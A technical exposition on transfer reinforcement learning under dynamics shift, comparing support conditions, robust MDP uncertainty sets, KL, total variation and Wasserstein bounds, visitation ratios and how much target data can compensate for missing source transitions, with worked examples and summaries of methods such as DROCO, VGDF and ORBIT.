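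Demand may differ between training and deployment by a total variation distance of up to ρ. Since demand determines the next stock level, the transition probabilities also differ by at most ρ. Some deployment transitions may never appear in training, for example when customers demand more than in any of the training data. The number of episodes OPROVI-TV needs is proportional to the largest possible order times the sum of the storage capacity and the backlog threshold. The largest possible demand doesn't affect this rate.

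Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the fail state is a simplification. A real shop with a large backlog could place an emergency order, but the model stops tracking the stock at that point, so the learned policy does not specify how to recover.

Placing the ball around the transition probabilities instead of around demand also makes nature stronger than it should be. Suppose the warehouse holds 100 units and demand never exceeds 10 in one period. No change in demand could exhaust the stock in one period, but the ball still lets nature move the shop to the fail state with probability ρ. The shop can't lower that risk by ordering more, even though extra stock is the obvious protection against a surge in demand.

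### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics say that worst-case policies are too cautious. The guarantees, at least, can be too cautious. In Lobel and Parr's worst case at γ = 0.99, a total variation ball of radius 0.01 guarantees a return of only 50.3 when the source return is 100. The source data don't indicate whether 0.01 is the right radius.

However, a pessimistic score does not always lead to careful behaviour. In a deterministic simulator with a fail state, the only distribution nature can choose within the source's support is the source's own (Proposition 4.2). The robust problem is then the ordinary one with a discount factor of γ(1−ρ) instead of γ. At ρ = 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if γ were 0.81. The agent becomes less patient but does not learn which actions are dangerous.

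In the example where a safe action leads to a reward of 0.8 per step and a risky one to 1, the robust agent therefore takes the risky action for every ρ below 1. At δ = 0.3, this choice lowers its return in the target by 0.9. The designer can fix this only by knowing where the danger is. If ρ is positive for the risky action and zero everywhere else, the robust return of the risky action is 9(1−ρ), and the agent switches to the safe one once ρ exceeds 0.2, which is the correct threshold. DARC did not switch until 0.83.

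Robust training also does not prepare the agent for transitions that are better in deployment than in training. Adding worse possibilities around the delivery robot's source environment gives the robot no reason to try the door, so it still earns 5.4 instead of 9.

One reply to the critics is to limit how much nature can change at once. Grand-Clément covers several sets of this kind, including one called "lightning does not strike twice". In the three-state example, letting nature interfere at only one step raises the guaranteed return from 4.26 to 8.1. But nature's choices then depend on one another, so the simple robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

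A milder restriction makes the actions in each state share one budget of deviation. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that this makes the model less conservative and typically leads to better policies, but that the best policies may all be random. Suppose the risky and safe actions at "start" share a budget of 0.3 and no other transitions can deviate. Always taking the risky action guarantees 6.3, and always taking the safe one guarantees about 5.0. Taking the risky action four ninths of the time guarantees 6.8, because using the budget on one action leaves less for the other.

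Designers can also use what they know about the causes of uncertainty. If many transitions depend on the same friction coefficient, the worst case should not use a different coefficient for each. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) builds its uncertainty sets from such shared parameters. Its experiments produced much tighter sets and better policies, with improvements of orders of magnitude in several cases, and the guarantees remained valid. The approach depends on the model having the right parameters. For example, a friction coefficient can't represent a floor that gives way.

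Experimental results are mixed. The benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares 14 robust methods and two standard ones under 44 kinds of disturbance. Robust methods that could interact with an environment during training generally improved on their standard counterparts more than those that learned from fixed logs did, possibly because the logs contained few examples of the disturbances. Methods also did not always perform best under the kind of change they were designed for, so an engineer shouldn't assume that a method designed for altered transitions will handle them best.

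### Robustness in training and in deployment

The methods that learn from a source log and a small target log try to correct for differences between the two environments. But the target can also change after engineers collect its log, for instance as a robot's joints wear out. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to handle both problems. They say earlier robust transfer methods, including a 2025 method by Le Pham Van and others, handled only one.

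Qiao and colleagues first measured how fragile existing policies are. They trained a policy with IGDF, which selects source data by similarity, on logs for a simulated hopper, then restricted the hopper's joints during testing. When the policy was trained with the full target log, its score fell by 18%, 41% and 72% under mild, medium and severe restrictions. With a tenth of the target log, it fell by 56%, 77% and 87%. They suggest that a policy trained on little target data overfits to the transitions in the log.

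Their method, DROCO, learns from target transitions in the ordinary way. For each source transition, it replaces the value of the next state with the lowest value among states within distance ε of that state. Qiao and colleagues prove that the estimated values are never too high if every next state that is possible in the target lies within ε of the one in the source log. This holds even if the supports don't overlap at all.

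Preparing for the worst case can make the estimate much too low. If the value changes by at most K per unit of distance, the estimate can be too low by up to 2γεK/(1−γ). For a foot that lands up to 2 centimetres from where the source puts it, with K at 20 per metre and γ = 0.9, this bound is 7.2 out of a maximum value of 10. The estimate can be even further off when disasters are rare. To cover a slip from "good" to "bad", ε has to be at least the distance between them, and the move from "start" then counts as worth 0 even if the slip has a probability of one in a billion.

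The guarantee for changes after training has an error. Qiao and colleagues measure such changes by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move. Their Proposition 4.2 wrongly equates the worst case within Wasserstein distance ε with moving each next state by at most ε, since a small share of the probability could also move a long way. Suppose "good" and "bad" are 10 units apart with no states in between, and source and target both always lead to "good" during training. If the target later slips to "bad" a tenth of the time at "start", the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1. With ε = 1, their theorem guarantees a return of at least 9, but the agent gets 8.1. The guarantee holds if every outcome shifts by only a small distance, but it does not cover a rare new outcome far from the usual one.

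In practice, DROCO replaces the fixed ε with several models of the target, trained on the target log, and takes the lowest value among the next states they predict. The strength of this penalty is adjustable, and on most tasks the full penalty or a weaker one worked best, which Qiao and colleagues take as a sign that the worst case tends to make values too low. As with MOBODY's penalty for disagreement, the models can't reveal a transition that is missing from the target log.

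Even so, DROCO did well in the unchanged target environment. Over 16 tasks with a tenth of the usual target data and source robots with restricted joints, it averaged 69.1, compared with 60.6 for OTDF and 60.3 for IGDF, and scored highest on nine. Caution therefore need not lower the return when data are scarce, since it also corrects overestimated values.

The half-cheetah results show both the drawback and the benefit of robustness. All three policies below learned from expert logs, with restricted joints in the source.

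| Method | Score in the unchanged target | Fall with mildly restricted joints | Fall with mildly altered body | Fall under the strongest adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGDF | 47.6 | over 50% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | over 50% | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% | 37.9% |

OTDF scored 12 points higher than DROCO before anything changed. With mildly restricted joints, OTDF fell below 40, while DROCO still scored 54.4. DROCO was less robust to an altered body, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the lack of such changes in the source data. This suggests that part of DROCO's robustness comes from training on similar changes rather than from preparing for the worst case.

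None of these tests involves a new obstacle in a particular place. Qiao and colleagues also tested mazes with changed layouts, but neither DROCO nor any of the methods they compared it with achieved meaningful scores there.

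## Whether zero probability is the right dividing line

Support deficiency and several of the methods above depend on whether a probability is exactly zero. A KL ball around the source can contain a target in which a one-in-a-million transition becomes common, but never one that allows a transition the source forbids. Yet an agent that learns from samples may not encounter the one-in-a-million transition during training, and would then be unable to distinguish it from a forbidden one.

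### A one-in-a-million chance of "bad"

Suppose the source in the three-state example moves from "start" to "bad" with probability 10⁻⁶, and the target still does so with probability 0.1. Full support now holds. The KL divergence of the target from the source is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001) ≈ −0.095 + 1.151 ≈ 1.06,

so every bound that needs a finite divergence applies. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to √(1.06/2) ≈ 0.73, while the true distance is still just under 0.1. The KL bound on the performance gap, averaged over the target occupancy, is 20.7. That is more than twice the largest possible return, and the true gap is still 0.9.

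The training data hardly change either. An agent that visits "start" 1,000 times in the source has a 0.1% chance of seeing "bad" at least once, and it needs about 3 million visits for a 95% chance. Importance weighting is now correct on average, because "bad" is possible and gets a weight of 100,000. But if we again subtract 1 from every reward, so that "bad" is worth −10 and "good" is worth 0, estimating the target return with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 81 million visits to "start" in the source, compared with about 730 in the target.

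The KL bound loosens gradually as the source probability approaches zero. Each tenfold decrease in that probability adds only 0.23 to the divergence. Pinsker's upper bound on the total variation distance exceeds 1, and so becomes useless, once the source probability falls below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

KL divergence obscures the problem because it averages the log ratio of target to source probability. In the example, the ratio is 0.9 for nine tenths of the target's probability and 100,000 for the rest. The divergence is the same, 1.06, for a source that makes every target outcome 2.9 times rarer and puts the other 65% of its probability elsewhere. With that source, about three times as many samples would make up the difference. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a study of how language models' early training prepares them for later training, therefore uses the whole distribution of the log ratio,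 called the coverage profile.

The same idea applies to transitions. For any number N, we can add up the target probability of all next states that are more than N times as likely in the target as in the source. As N grows, this total approaches the unseen mass. At N = 1,000 it is 0.1 in the example, whether the source gives "bad" a probability of 10⁻⁶ or zero. Setting N according to the number of available samples shifts the question from whether the source can produce a transition to how many samples are needed to cover it. Like the unseen mass, this total depends on target probabilities that the engineer doesn't know.

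### Full support through noise

Eysenbach and colleagues suggested adding noise to a deterministic simulator so that it covers more of the target's transitions. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in theory it gives full support however small its variance.

Suppose a simulated foot lands on a hard floor, with normally distributed noise in its height (standard deviation 1 millimetre). In the target environment, the foot sinks 2 centimetres into sand, with the same noise. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is 20²/2 = 200. This is finite, but the simulated foot reaches a depth of 2 centimetres with probability 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹, so no feasible amount of training will include it.

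With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the divergence falls to 2 and the foot reaches that depth in 2.3% of steps. But the robot has to learn to walk while its feet jump at random by about a centimetre. It also learns little about sand, because the noise moves the foot below the surface without adding the forces that sand would exert there.

Exact zeros still matter in practice. Simulation often takes little compute, and a billion visits to "start" would produce the one-in-a-million transition about 1,000 times. An engineer who knows that the simulator contains the transition can also make it more frequent during training and correct for this with weights. If the simulator's rules forbid the transition, neither remedy works, and someone has to change the rules.

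### The supremal visitation ratio

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, by He, Liu, Wang and Xu, replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number. It considers an agent that explores the source and wants a policy for the worst environment in an uncertainty set. Let d_h(s) be the probability that a policy is in state s at step h in the source, and let q_h(s) be the same probability under the worst transitions for that policy. The supremal visitation ratio is

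C_vr = the largest value of q_h(s)/d_h(s) over all policies, steps and states.

Suppose nature can add 0.1 to the probability of "bad" at "start" and can change nothing else. The ratio is 11 if the source probability is 0.01, about 100,000 if it is 10⁻⁶, and infinite if it is zero. If nature can change nothing, the ratio is 1.

The ratio matters because the source's visit rate d determines how much data the agent collects in a state, while the worst case's visit rate q determines how much errors there affect the robust return. After K episodes the agent has visited a state about K × d times, so its estimates there have errors of order 1/√(Kd). Since d is at least q/C_vr, the effect of these errors on the robust return, weighted by q, is at most of order √(C_vr × q/K).

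The learning algorithm, ORBIT (Online Robust Bellman Iteration), plans and explores in much the same way as OPROVI-TV. It also handles KL and chi-squared sets, and a softer problem in which nature can choose any transitions but pays a price for straying from the source's. With total variation sets, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best robust value is of order

C_vr × S³ × A × H⁴ / ε²,

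up to logarithmic factors, with S, A and H as in OPROVI-TV's rate. He and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some environment makes the regret after K episodes at least of order √(C_vr × K). ORBIT's regret grows in the same way with C_vr and K, so a better algorithm could improve only the dependence on S, A and H. If the ratio is a hundred times larger, learning takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

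### A hard problem with full support

The lower bound comes from a two-step problem. The agent moves from the start to a critical state with small probability p, and otherwise to a state where the reward is always 1. In the critical state, one action is slightly better than the rest, but the rewards are noisy. With a total variation ball of radius one half, nature can raise the probability of the critical state from p to p + ½.

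In the hardest version, p shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. With ten actions, the critical state occurs in about one in 2.1 million source episodes but in half of all episodes in the worst case, so C_vr is about a million. In general, the regret is at least of order 2^A × √K. Every transition in this problem has nonzero probability in the source, so full support does not guarantee efficient learning.

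Fail states rule out this kind of problem. He et al. show that with fail states and a total variation ball, the worst-case transitions make no other next state more likely than it was in training. A state where choices matter therefore stays rare if it was rare in training.

A bounded ratio is sufficient for efficient learning, but an infinite one doesn't always prevent it. For example, a fail state that the source never reaches makes the ratio infinite without making learning inefficient. The definition can also be too strict because it compares the same policy at the same step. In the robot example, the robot is one step from its goal at step 1 and pushes forward. The push always works in the source, so the robot is never in that position at step 2. If the push can fail in the worst case, the ratio is infinite, even though the robot can learn about that position at step 1.

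### Do KL and chi-squared sets avoid rare states?

Ghosh and colleagues chose KL and chi-squared sets to avoid the problem of rare states, but their lower bound shows that KL sets don't avoid it. With KL sets, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/P_min, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability in the source under the best robust policy. If P_min is 10⁻⁶, 1/P_min is a million.

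Their bounds for chi-squared sets don't contain this factor, but they grow in proportion to 1 + σ, where σ is the radius of the set. Within that radius, the probability of one outcome can rise from p to at most p + √(σp(1−p)). At σ = 1, a one-in-a-million transition can become at most about a one-in-a-thousand transition. The set includes the target with δ = 0.1 only if its radius is at least about 10,000, which makes the sample bound about 5,000 times as large as at σ = 1. A small chi-squared ball is easy to learn from because it leaves out targets in which rare transitions become common. A KL ball contains the δ = 0.1 target at a radius of 1.06.

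*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) later extended the theory to problems with very many states. Its bounds use the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how often new experience can expose an error in the agent's value estimates that earlier experience did not. It assumes that the source covers every environment in the set, and warns that learning may otherwise take exponentially many samples. The two-step problem above meets that assumption and is still exponentially hard, so coverage alone is not enough to make learning efficient.

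### Experiments with rare states

He and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio in a three-step problem. With probability β, the agent reaches a junction with ten possible actions. Otherwise it collects a reward of ½. At the junction, one action earns a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and each of the other nine earns it with probability ½. Nature can shift a third of the probability at each step, which makes C_vr equal to 3 + 1/β.

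At β = 0.1 the ratio is 13, and in 1,000 episodes the agent reaches the junction about 100 times, enough to try each action about ten times. At β = 0.001 the ratio is 1,003, and the agent reaches the junction only once on average. A wrong choice there lowers the robust return by about 0.11 from its best value of 0.5. When ORBIT trained for 1,000 episodes, its policies fell further below the best return as β decreased, as the theory predicts.

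In the Frozen Lake test, an agent has 25 steps to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. In the source, it moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. In the targets, the ice also reverses the agent's chosen direction with a probability of up to 0.3. ORBIT's policies did better than non-robust ones in most of these targets.

This is a case of deficient support, though He and colleagues don't describe it as one. On open ice, an agent that tries to move forwards never moves backwards in the source, but does so up to 27% of the time in the target. No KL or chi-squared ball around the source contains such a target, so the robust guarantee with those sets doesn't apply. It probably helps that the agent learns about the square behind it from other moves.

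### Measuring how far apart the outcomes are

Visitation ratios and KL divergence both treat two next states as unrelated unless they are identical. Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, leads to a bound that holds even when the distributions don't overlap.

The bound follows from the telescoping lemma. Pair the target's next states with the source's according to some plan for moving the probability. G, the effect of swapping a single transition, is then the average difference in V_src within a pair. If V_src changes by at most L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition), that difference is at most L times the distance between the two states. Choosing the plan with the smallest average distance gives |G| ≤ L × W(s, a), where W is the Wasserstein distance between P_tar and P_src, and so

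gap ≤ γL/(1−γ) × E[ W(s, a) ], with (s, a) drawn from d_tar.

This result extends Luo and colleagues' bound for deterministic environments to stochastic ones. The total variation bound is the special case in which every two different states are one unit apart, because W is then the total variation distance and L is the range of the values.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the advantage of the Wasserstein distance with an environment that randomly adds a fixed amount to the state or subtracts it. Suppose a trolley rolls left or right with equal probability, by 10 centimetres in the source and 10.5 in the target. From any given position, the source and target share no next state, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. At γ = 0.9, that total variation distance gives a useless bound of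 90. The Wasserstein distance is half a centimetre, so if value changes by at most 20 per metre, the bound is 9 × 20 × 0.005 = 0.9.

The figure of 20 per metre needs a justification. Suppose the reward changes by at most K_R per metre, and two runs that start close together and share their random outcomes end up at most K times as far apart after one step. Adding up the discounted differences in reward gives

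L ≤ K_R × (1 + γK + γ²K² + …) = K_R/(1−γK), provided γK is below 1.

With γ = 0.9 and K_R = 2, L is 20 when K = 1 and 200 when K = 1.1, which raises the trolley's bound from 0.9 to 9. From K = 1.12 upwards, the sum diverges and there is no bound. Asadi and colleagues prove the combined result, in which K is the smaller of the two environments' constants. One of their examples, a grid world with obstacles, has K = 2. If both environments have that constant, the bound exists only for γ below one half.

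Their theorem uses a fixed sequence of actions. For a policy that reacts to the state, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound that also depends on how smoothly the policy's actions vary with the state, since a small error in the state can change its next action.

### The cliff edge

A Wasserstein bound is reliable only if its assumption about how fast value changes with distance holds. Suppose a robot takes one step along a ledge. In the source, its foot lands 1 centimetre inside the edge, and it earns 1 per step from then on. In the target, its foot lands 1 centimetre beyond the edge, and it falls and earns nothing. The true gap is 0.9 × 10 = 9. An engineer who assumes that value changes by at most 20 per metre gets a bound of 9 × 0.1 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.36, which is 25 times too small.

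For these two landing points, L has to be at least 500 per metre. But the foot could land even closer to the edge, on either side of it, so no finite L works for the whole ledge. Using 500 everywhere would also make the bound too loose in places where nothing dangerous happens. For example, the trolley's half-centimetre error would have a bound of 22.5.

Jumps like this are common. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) derives a constant of the same form for the best achievable values, and uses a reward that jumps between neighbouring states as a counterexample. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) states that the usual smoothness conditions often fail in continuous problems, and proposes a coarser one.

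Changing the definition of distance can help. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the choice of distance changes which outcomes count as a good match. Counting a centimetre across the edge as ten metres would solve the ledge problem, but the engineer would have to know where the edge is.

### Comparing values directly

The purpose of L is to convert a distance between states into a difference in value. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, by Xu, Bai and colleagues, skips the conversion. Its main bound uses the version of the telescoping lemma with source visits and target values:

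J_tar(π) ≥ J_src(π) − γ/(1−γ) × E[ |average of V_tar under P_src − average of V_tar under P_tar| ],

with the outer average over d_src. On the ledge the difference in value is 10 and the bound on the loss is 9, which is exact. For the lamp that is sometimes lit in the source and never in the target, the difference is zero, whereas DARC's correction was minus infinity.

Xu and colleagues show the effect in a grid world whose layout differs between source and target. The agent has to leave a room to reach a goal. At four positions on the way, an action leads to one square in the source and a different square in the target. DARC penalises the source transitions there so heavily that its agent stays in the room. But the two squares have similar values in the target, so an agent that compares values treats the transitions as usable and finds the goal.

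Their algorithm, VGDF, works with an agent that takes one target step for every ten source steps. It trains several models of the target's transitions on the target data. For each source transition, every model predicts where the same action would have led in the target, and a learned value function scores each prediction. VGDF fits a normal distribution to these scores and computes the likelihood, under that distribution, of the value of the source's actual next state. It keeps the 25% of source transitions with the highest likelihood and trains on them together with the target data. A fixed limit on the difference between source and target values would be hard to set because values differ in scale between tasks and change during training.

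The likelihood also depends on how much the models agree. If the values of their predictions vary widely, the normal distribution is wide and flat, and even a source transition at its centre gets a low likelihood. VGDF therefore tends to choose source transitions where the target's behaviour is already fairly certain.

With 100,000 steps in the target environment, VGDF matched or beat an agent trained there for a million steps on four of eight simulated tasks. Fine-tuning a source policy beat VGDF on two of the tasks. VGDF's success did not always depend on its filter, since a version that kept all the source data did very well on robots with restricted joints, though it failed on robots with altered limbs.

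Another test compares the two kinds of measure more directly. The agent had a fixed source log and could take 100,000 steps in the target. H2O, an existing method, lowered the estimated value of source transitions according to the estimated difference in transition probabilities between source and target. VGDF selected source transitions by value and also imitated the logged actions.

| Change in the target | All source data | H2O | VGDF with imitation |
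|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, restricted back thigh joint | 2,439 | 5,761 | 4,834 |
| Half-cheetah, no thighs | 2,211 | 3,023 | 3,910 |
| Hopper, restricted hip joints | 2,607 | 2,435 | 2,785 |
| Hopper, short feet | 2,144 | 868 | 3,060 |
| Walker, restricted right thigh joint | 709 | 3,743 | 3,000 |
| Walker, no right thigh | 872 | 2,600 | 3,293 |

VGDF was best on all three robots with altered limbs, while H2O was best on two of the three with restricted joints, so neither measure is clearly better for choosing data. The imitation also makes it hard to tell how much of VGDF's advantage comes from comparing values.

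Wasserstein distance can also guide the choice of training data. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) estimates the distance between the source and target environments' next-state distributions and trains on source transitions where this distance is small. It also encourages the agent to explore the target environment where the distance is large, rather than stay where the two environments overlap.

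Comparing values also has limits. Like BOSA's filter, VGDF can't add a transition that the source lacks. V_tar measures value only under the current policy, so two next states may have the same value even though one has a better action available. Transitions that are interchangeable for evaluating a policy may therefore not be equally useful for improving it.

### Learning from the source and losing in the target

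These measures disagree because visitation ratios concern how much source experience an agent needs before it can act well in the target's states, while total variation, Wasserstein and value differences concern how much return a given policy loses. The three-state example shows the difference. The last column gives the target's probability of reaching "bad" divided by the source's.

| Probability of "bad" in the source | In the target | Performance gap | Expected visits to "bad" in 1,000 source episodes | Ratio |
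|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | infinite |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 8.55 | 50 | 20 |

Whether the probability is exactly zero makes no visible difference to the gap, and with 1,000 episodes it makes almost no difference to what the agent can learn. The last row has by far the largest gap, but the agent visits "bad" often enough in training to learn what to do there, if any action helps.

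The trolley is the reverse case. The source never produces any of the target's landing points from the same position, so a ratio based on exact positions can be infinite, yet the loss is at most 0.9. An agent that generalises from nearby positions would also have little trouble learning there. In continuous problems, a ratio is informative only if it is based on visits to regions small enough that the same action works throughout each one.

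Learning still depends on coverage when the Wasserstein distance is small. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies agents that learn from a log and prepare for every distribution of contexts within some transport distance of the logged one. Its regret bound still contains a coverage coefficient, which is at least as large as it would be if the agents did not prepare for the worst case, because the worst distribution may put more weight on contexts that are rare in the log.

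For learning, the useful comparison is between how often a state occurs in the source and how many samples the engineer can collect. For the loss of a fixed policy, it is between the values of the outcomes in the source and target environments. The engineer can count visits in the source, but has to get the target's frequencies and values from prior knowledge or target data.

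## How much target data can replace missing coverage

If nobody can add a missing transition to the source, the agent needs at least some experience from the target, because source data alone can leave it with a choice it has no way of getting right.

Suppose that in the source, a robot at "start" always moves to "good", where it earns a reward of 1 per step forever. In two possible targets, A and B, it instead falls over on that first step with probability 0.1, whatever it does. It then has one chance to get up, by rolling left (action 0) or right (action 1). In target A, rolling left takes it to "good", and rolling right leaves it on the ground forever without reward. In target B, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

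With γ = 0.9, the fallen state has value 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the robot rolls the correct way and 0 if it rolls the wrong way. The robot reaches this state after one step with probability 0.1, so always rolling the wrong way lowers the return by 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81. A policy that rolls left with probability q loses 0.81(1−q) in target A and 0.81q in target B. These losses add up to 0.81, so every policy loses at least 0.405 in one of the targets. The best possible return in either target is 8.91.

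The robot never falls in the source, so the source data are the same for both targets, and no number of extra source episodes would help. The loss depends on the mistake being permanent. If the robot could keep trying, it would lose only about 0.07 by rolling in a random direction each time.

Each of the four views avoids this argument by making a further assumption. Supporters of coverage want a source in which the robot also falls, but that is not enough. If the simulated robot got up half the time whichever way it rolled, the source would cover both targets and still not show which one is real. The weights that correct the source data must come from target samples. Supporters of restriction assume that some good policy avoids the fall, and here none does. Generating the missing transitions works if the target log contains falls, or if the robot's other movements reveal which way it can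 roll. Supporters of robust training accept the loss, since rolling each way with equal probability guarantees 8.505 in both targets. Robust training with a fail state assumes that neither roll works.

A little target data solves the problem. There is a 95% chance that at least one of 29 target episodes contains a fall, and a single attempt to get up is enough to learn which way of getting up works.

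### Seeing a missing transition at least once

If a transition has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n visits to its state and action is (1−p)^n. When p is small, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore takes about 3/p visits. The last column shows the loss in the three-state example when the transition to "bad" has probability p.

| Probability of the transition | Visits needed to see it with 95% probability | Loss in the three-state example |
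|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 0.009 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 0.000009 |

Rarer transitions are harder to find, but they reduce expected return less if the agent faces the risk only once. But when the agent faces a risk of 0.001 at every step, with γ = 0.99, that risk can lower an expected return of 100 by 9.

The visit counts in the table are for a single state and action. An action that makes up 1% of a target log of 5,000 transitions has 50 visits, enough to reveal only transitions with a probability of about 6% or more.

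By the same calculation, if n visits produce no new outcome, an engineer can be 95% confident that the unseen mass is below about 3/n. Suppose the 5,000 logged transitions come from the policy that the engineer wants to deploy, and that each state-action pair appears as often as in that policy's discounted occupancy. If none of the transitions is new, the average unseen mass is at most about 0.0006 by the same 95% limit. At γ = 0.99, missing transitions then contribute at most 9,900 × 0.0006 ≈ 5.9 to the total variation bound. This is one of the few bounds that an engineer can evaluate from data, but it applies only to that policy, because one that takes other actions may encounter other missing transitions.

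The engineer also has to recognise an outcome as new. With access to the simulator's rules, they can check whether the simulator could produce it. With only a source log, they can't be sure, although the uncertainty hardly matters after a million source visits without "bad". In continuous problems almost no next state repeats exactly, so someone has to decide how far a state must be from the source's outcomes to count as new. Researchers often use a classifier for this.

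### What a domain classifier can detect

DARC's classifiers estimate the log ratio of target to source probability from examples of both. At δ = 0.1, the first ten target visits to "start" have a 35% chance of all leading to "good". If they do, the two datasets look the same at "start", and a classifier that fits them exactly gives a correction of zero, as it would for identical environments. The data don't determine its output for a move to "bad", because neither dataset contains an example.

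If one of 29 target visits leads to "bad", the correction for "good" becomes ln(28/29) ≈ −0.035, a third of the true value of −0.105. As before, DARC does not use the move to "bad" itself.

An engineer might instead use the classifier's accuracy to detect missing transitions. With equal numbers of source and target examples from "start", the best possible accuracy is (1+δ)/2, which is 55% at δ = 0.1 and 50.5% at δ = 0.01. Distinguishing 50.5% from guessing would take about 38,000 test examples. Seeing the missing transition once takes 299 target visits, and someone who knows the simulator's rules needs to see it only once to recognize that it is missing from the source. Because accuracy averages over all examples, the few that matter barely change it, so it is better to inspect the target transitions that the source cannot produce.

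Classifiers also have to generalise from few examples when states are continuous. Lyu and colleagues designed OTDF partly because they found that methods based on classifiers or contrastive scores still need a lot of target data to work well.

### How much weight to give the source

A learner with a small target log can train on that log, on the source data or on a mixture of the two. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for this choice. Many offline algorithms estimate the return from each state and action, and repeatedly update that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The paper's learner minimises the squared error of these updates, with weight λ on the source data and 1−λ on the N target transitions.

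Suppose that the state-action pairs in the target log are as frequent there as in the source data. The bound on the expected extra error from one update is then

(1−λ)² × ς + λ² × ξ + e^(−NC) × ξ.

Here ς is the variance of the target updates divided by the number of visits, at the pair where this ratio is largest. ξ is the largest squared difference between the updates that the source and target would give with unlimited data. The final term allows for pairs missing from the log, and C is the probability of the target's rarest pair.

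This is a bias-variance trade-off, in which a small log gives noisy estimates and the source gives precise but biased ones. The bound is smallest at

λ* = ς / (ς + ξ).

If pairs are β times as frequent in the target log as in the source data, the best weight is βς/(βς + ξ). The squares in the bound make a mixture worthwhile, unlike in the first TCE bound of Kim and colleagues.

In the three-state example at δ = 0.1, suppose the learner already has the correct values for "good" and "bad". The source update for "start" is 9 and the target update is 8.1, so ξ = 0.9² = 0.81. A single target visit gives 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The variance is 7.29, so after n visits ς = 7.29/n. With nine visits, ς equals ξ, and the learner should weight the datasets equally. With 100 visits, the best weight on the source is about 0.08.

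At the best weight, the first two terms of the bound add up to 7.29/(n+9), the error a learner would have with nine more target visits and no source data. Unlimited source data is therefore worth nine target visits, or (1−δ)/δ in general, which is close to the average number needed to see the missing transition once. The source is most useful before that transition appears, when the learner can't yet know how wrong the source is.

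This also makes the best weight hard to estimate. If every target visit so far has led to "good", the estimates of both ς and ξ are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal weight probably can't be computed in practice.

Their theorem requires every state-action pair, but not every transition, to have positive probability in both environments' data. A transition can therefore be missing from the source data if the state it leads to appears there, as when a push fails and leaves the robot where it was. The theorem does not cover states that can be reached only in the target environment. The example above satisfies the condition only if some source data start in "bad".

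The theorem is also weak as a guarantee of final performance. After many updates, the bound on the error of the estimated values is

( (1−λ)√ς + (λ + e^(−NC))√ξ ) / (1−γ).

With nine visits and equal weights, this is at least 9, when no value can exceed 10.

Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on five video games from the Procgen collection, where each level has a different layout. They used 1,000 target transitions from levels 100 to 199 and 40,000 source transitions from levels 0 to 99. They trained two standard offline algorithms on each game, using seven values of the weight λ from 0 to 1. In eight of the ten game-algorithm pairs, the best weight was not 0, 0.5 or 1.

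The best weight also changed as the theory predicts. In the Maze game, it rose from 0.4 to 0.8 when the source levels were switched to 50–149, half of which are also target levels. With that closer source and 4,000 target transitions, it fell to 0.2. The choice of weight mattered much more in some games than in others. With one algorithm and the original source levels, scores across the seven weights had a standard deviation of 1.51 around a mean of 3.58 in Miner, but only 0.13 around 2.29 in Caveflyer.

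### Learning in the target with help from the source

An agent that can act in the target can choose which data to collect. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a source dataset reduces the number of target samples such an agent needs. In the worst case, it saves at most a constant factor. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, any algorithm needs on the order of

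H³SA / ε²

target samples to come within ε of the best return, the same rate as without source data. This remains true even if the agent knows that the target's transitions are within total variation distance α of the source's, for any α of at least 48ε/H². With 20 steps and ε = 0.02, that is a distance of only 0.0024.

Small differences cause this difficulty. It takes about a million tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time, and knowing in advance that the coin is nearly fair doesn't help. A new outcome with probability 0.001 would show up within about 3,000 tosses. Missing transitions can likewise take much less data to discover than a slight change in familiar ones, so the lower bound does not mean that they are especially hard to discover.

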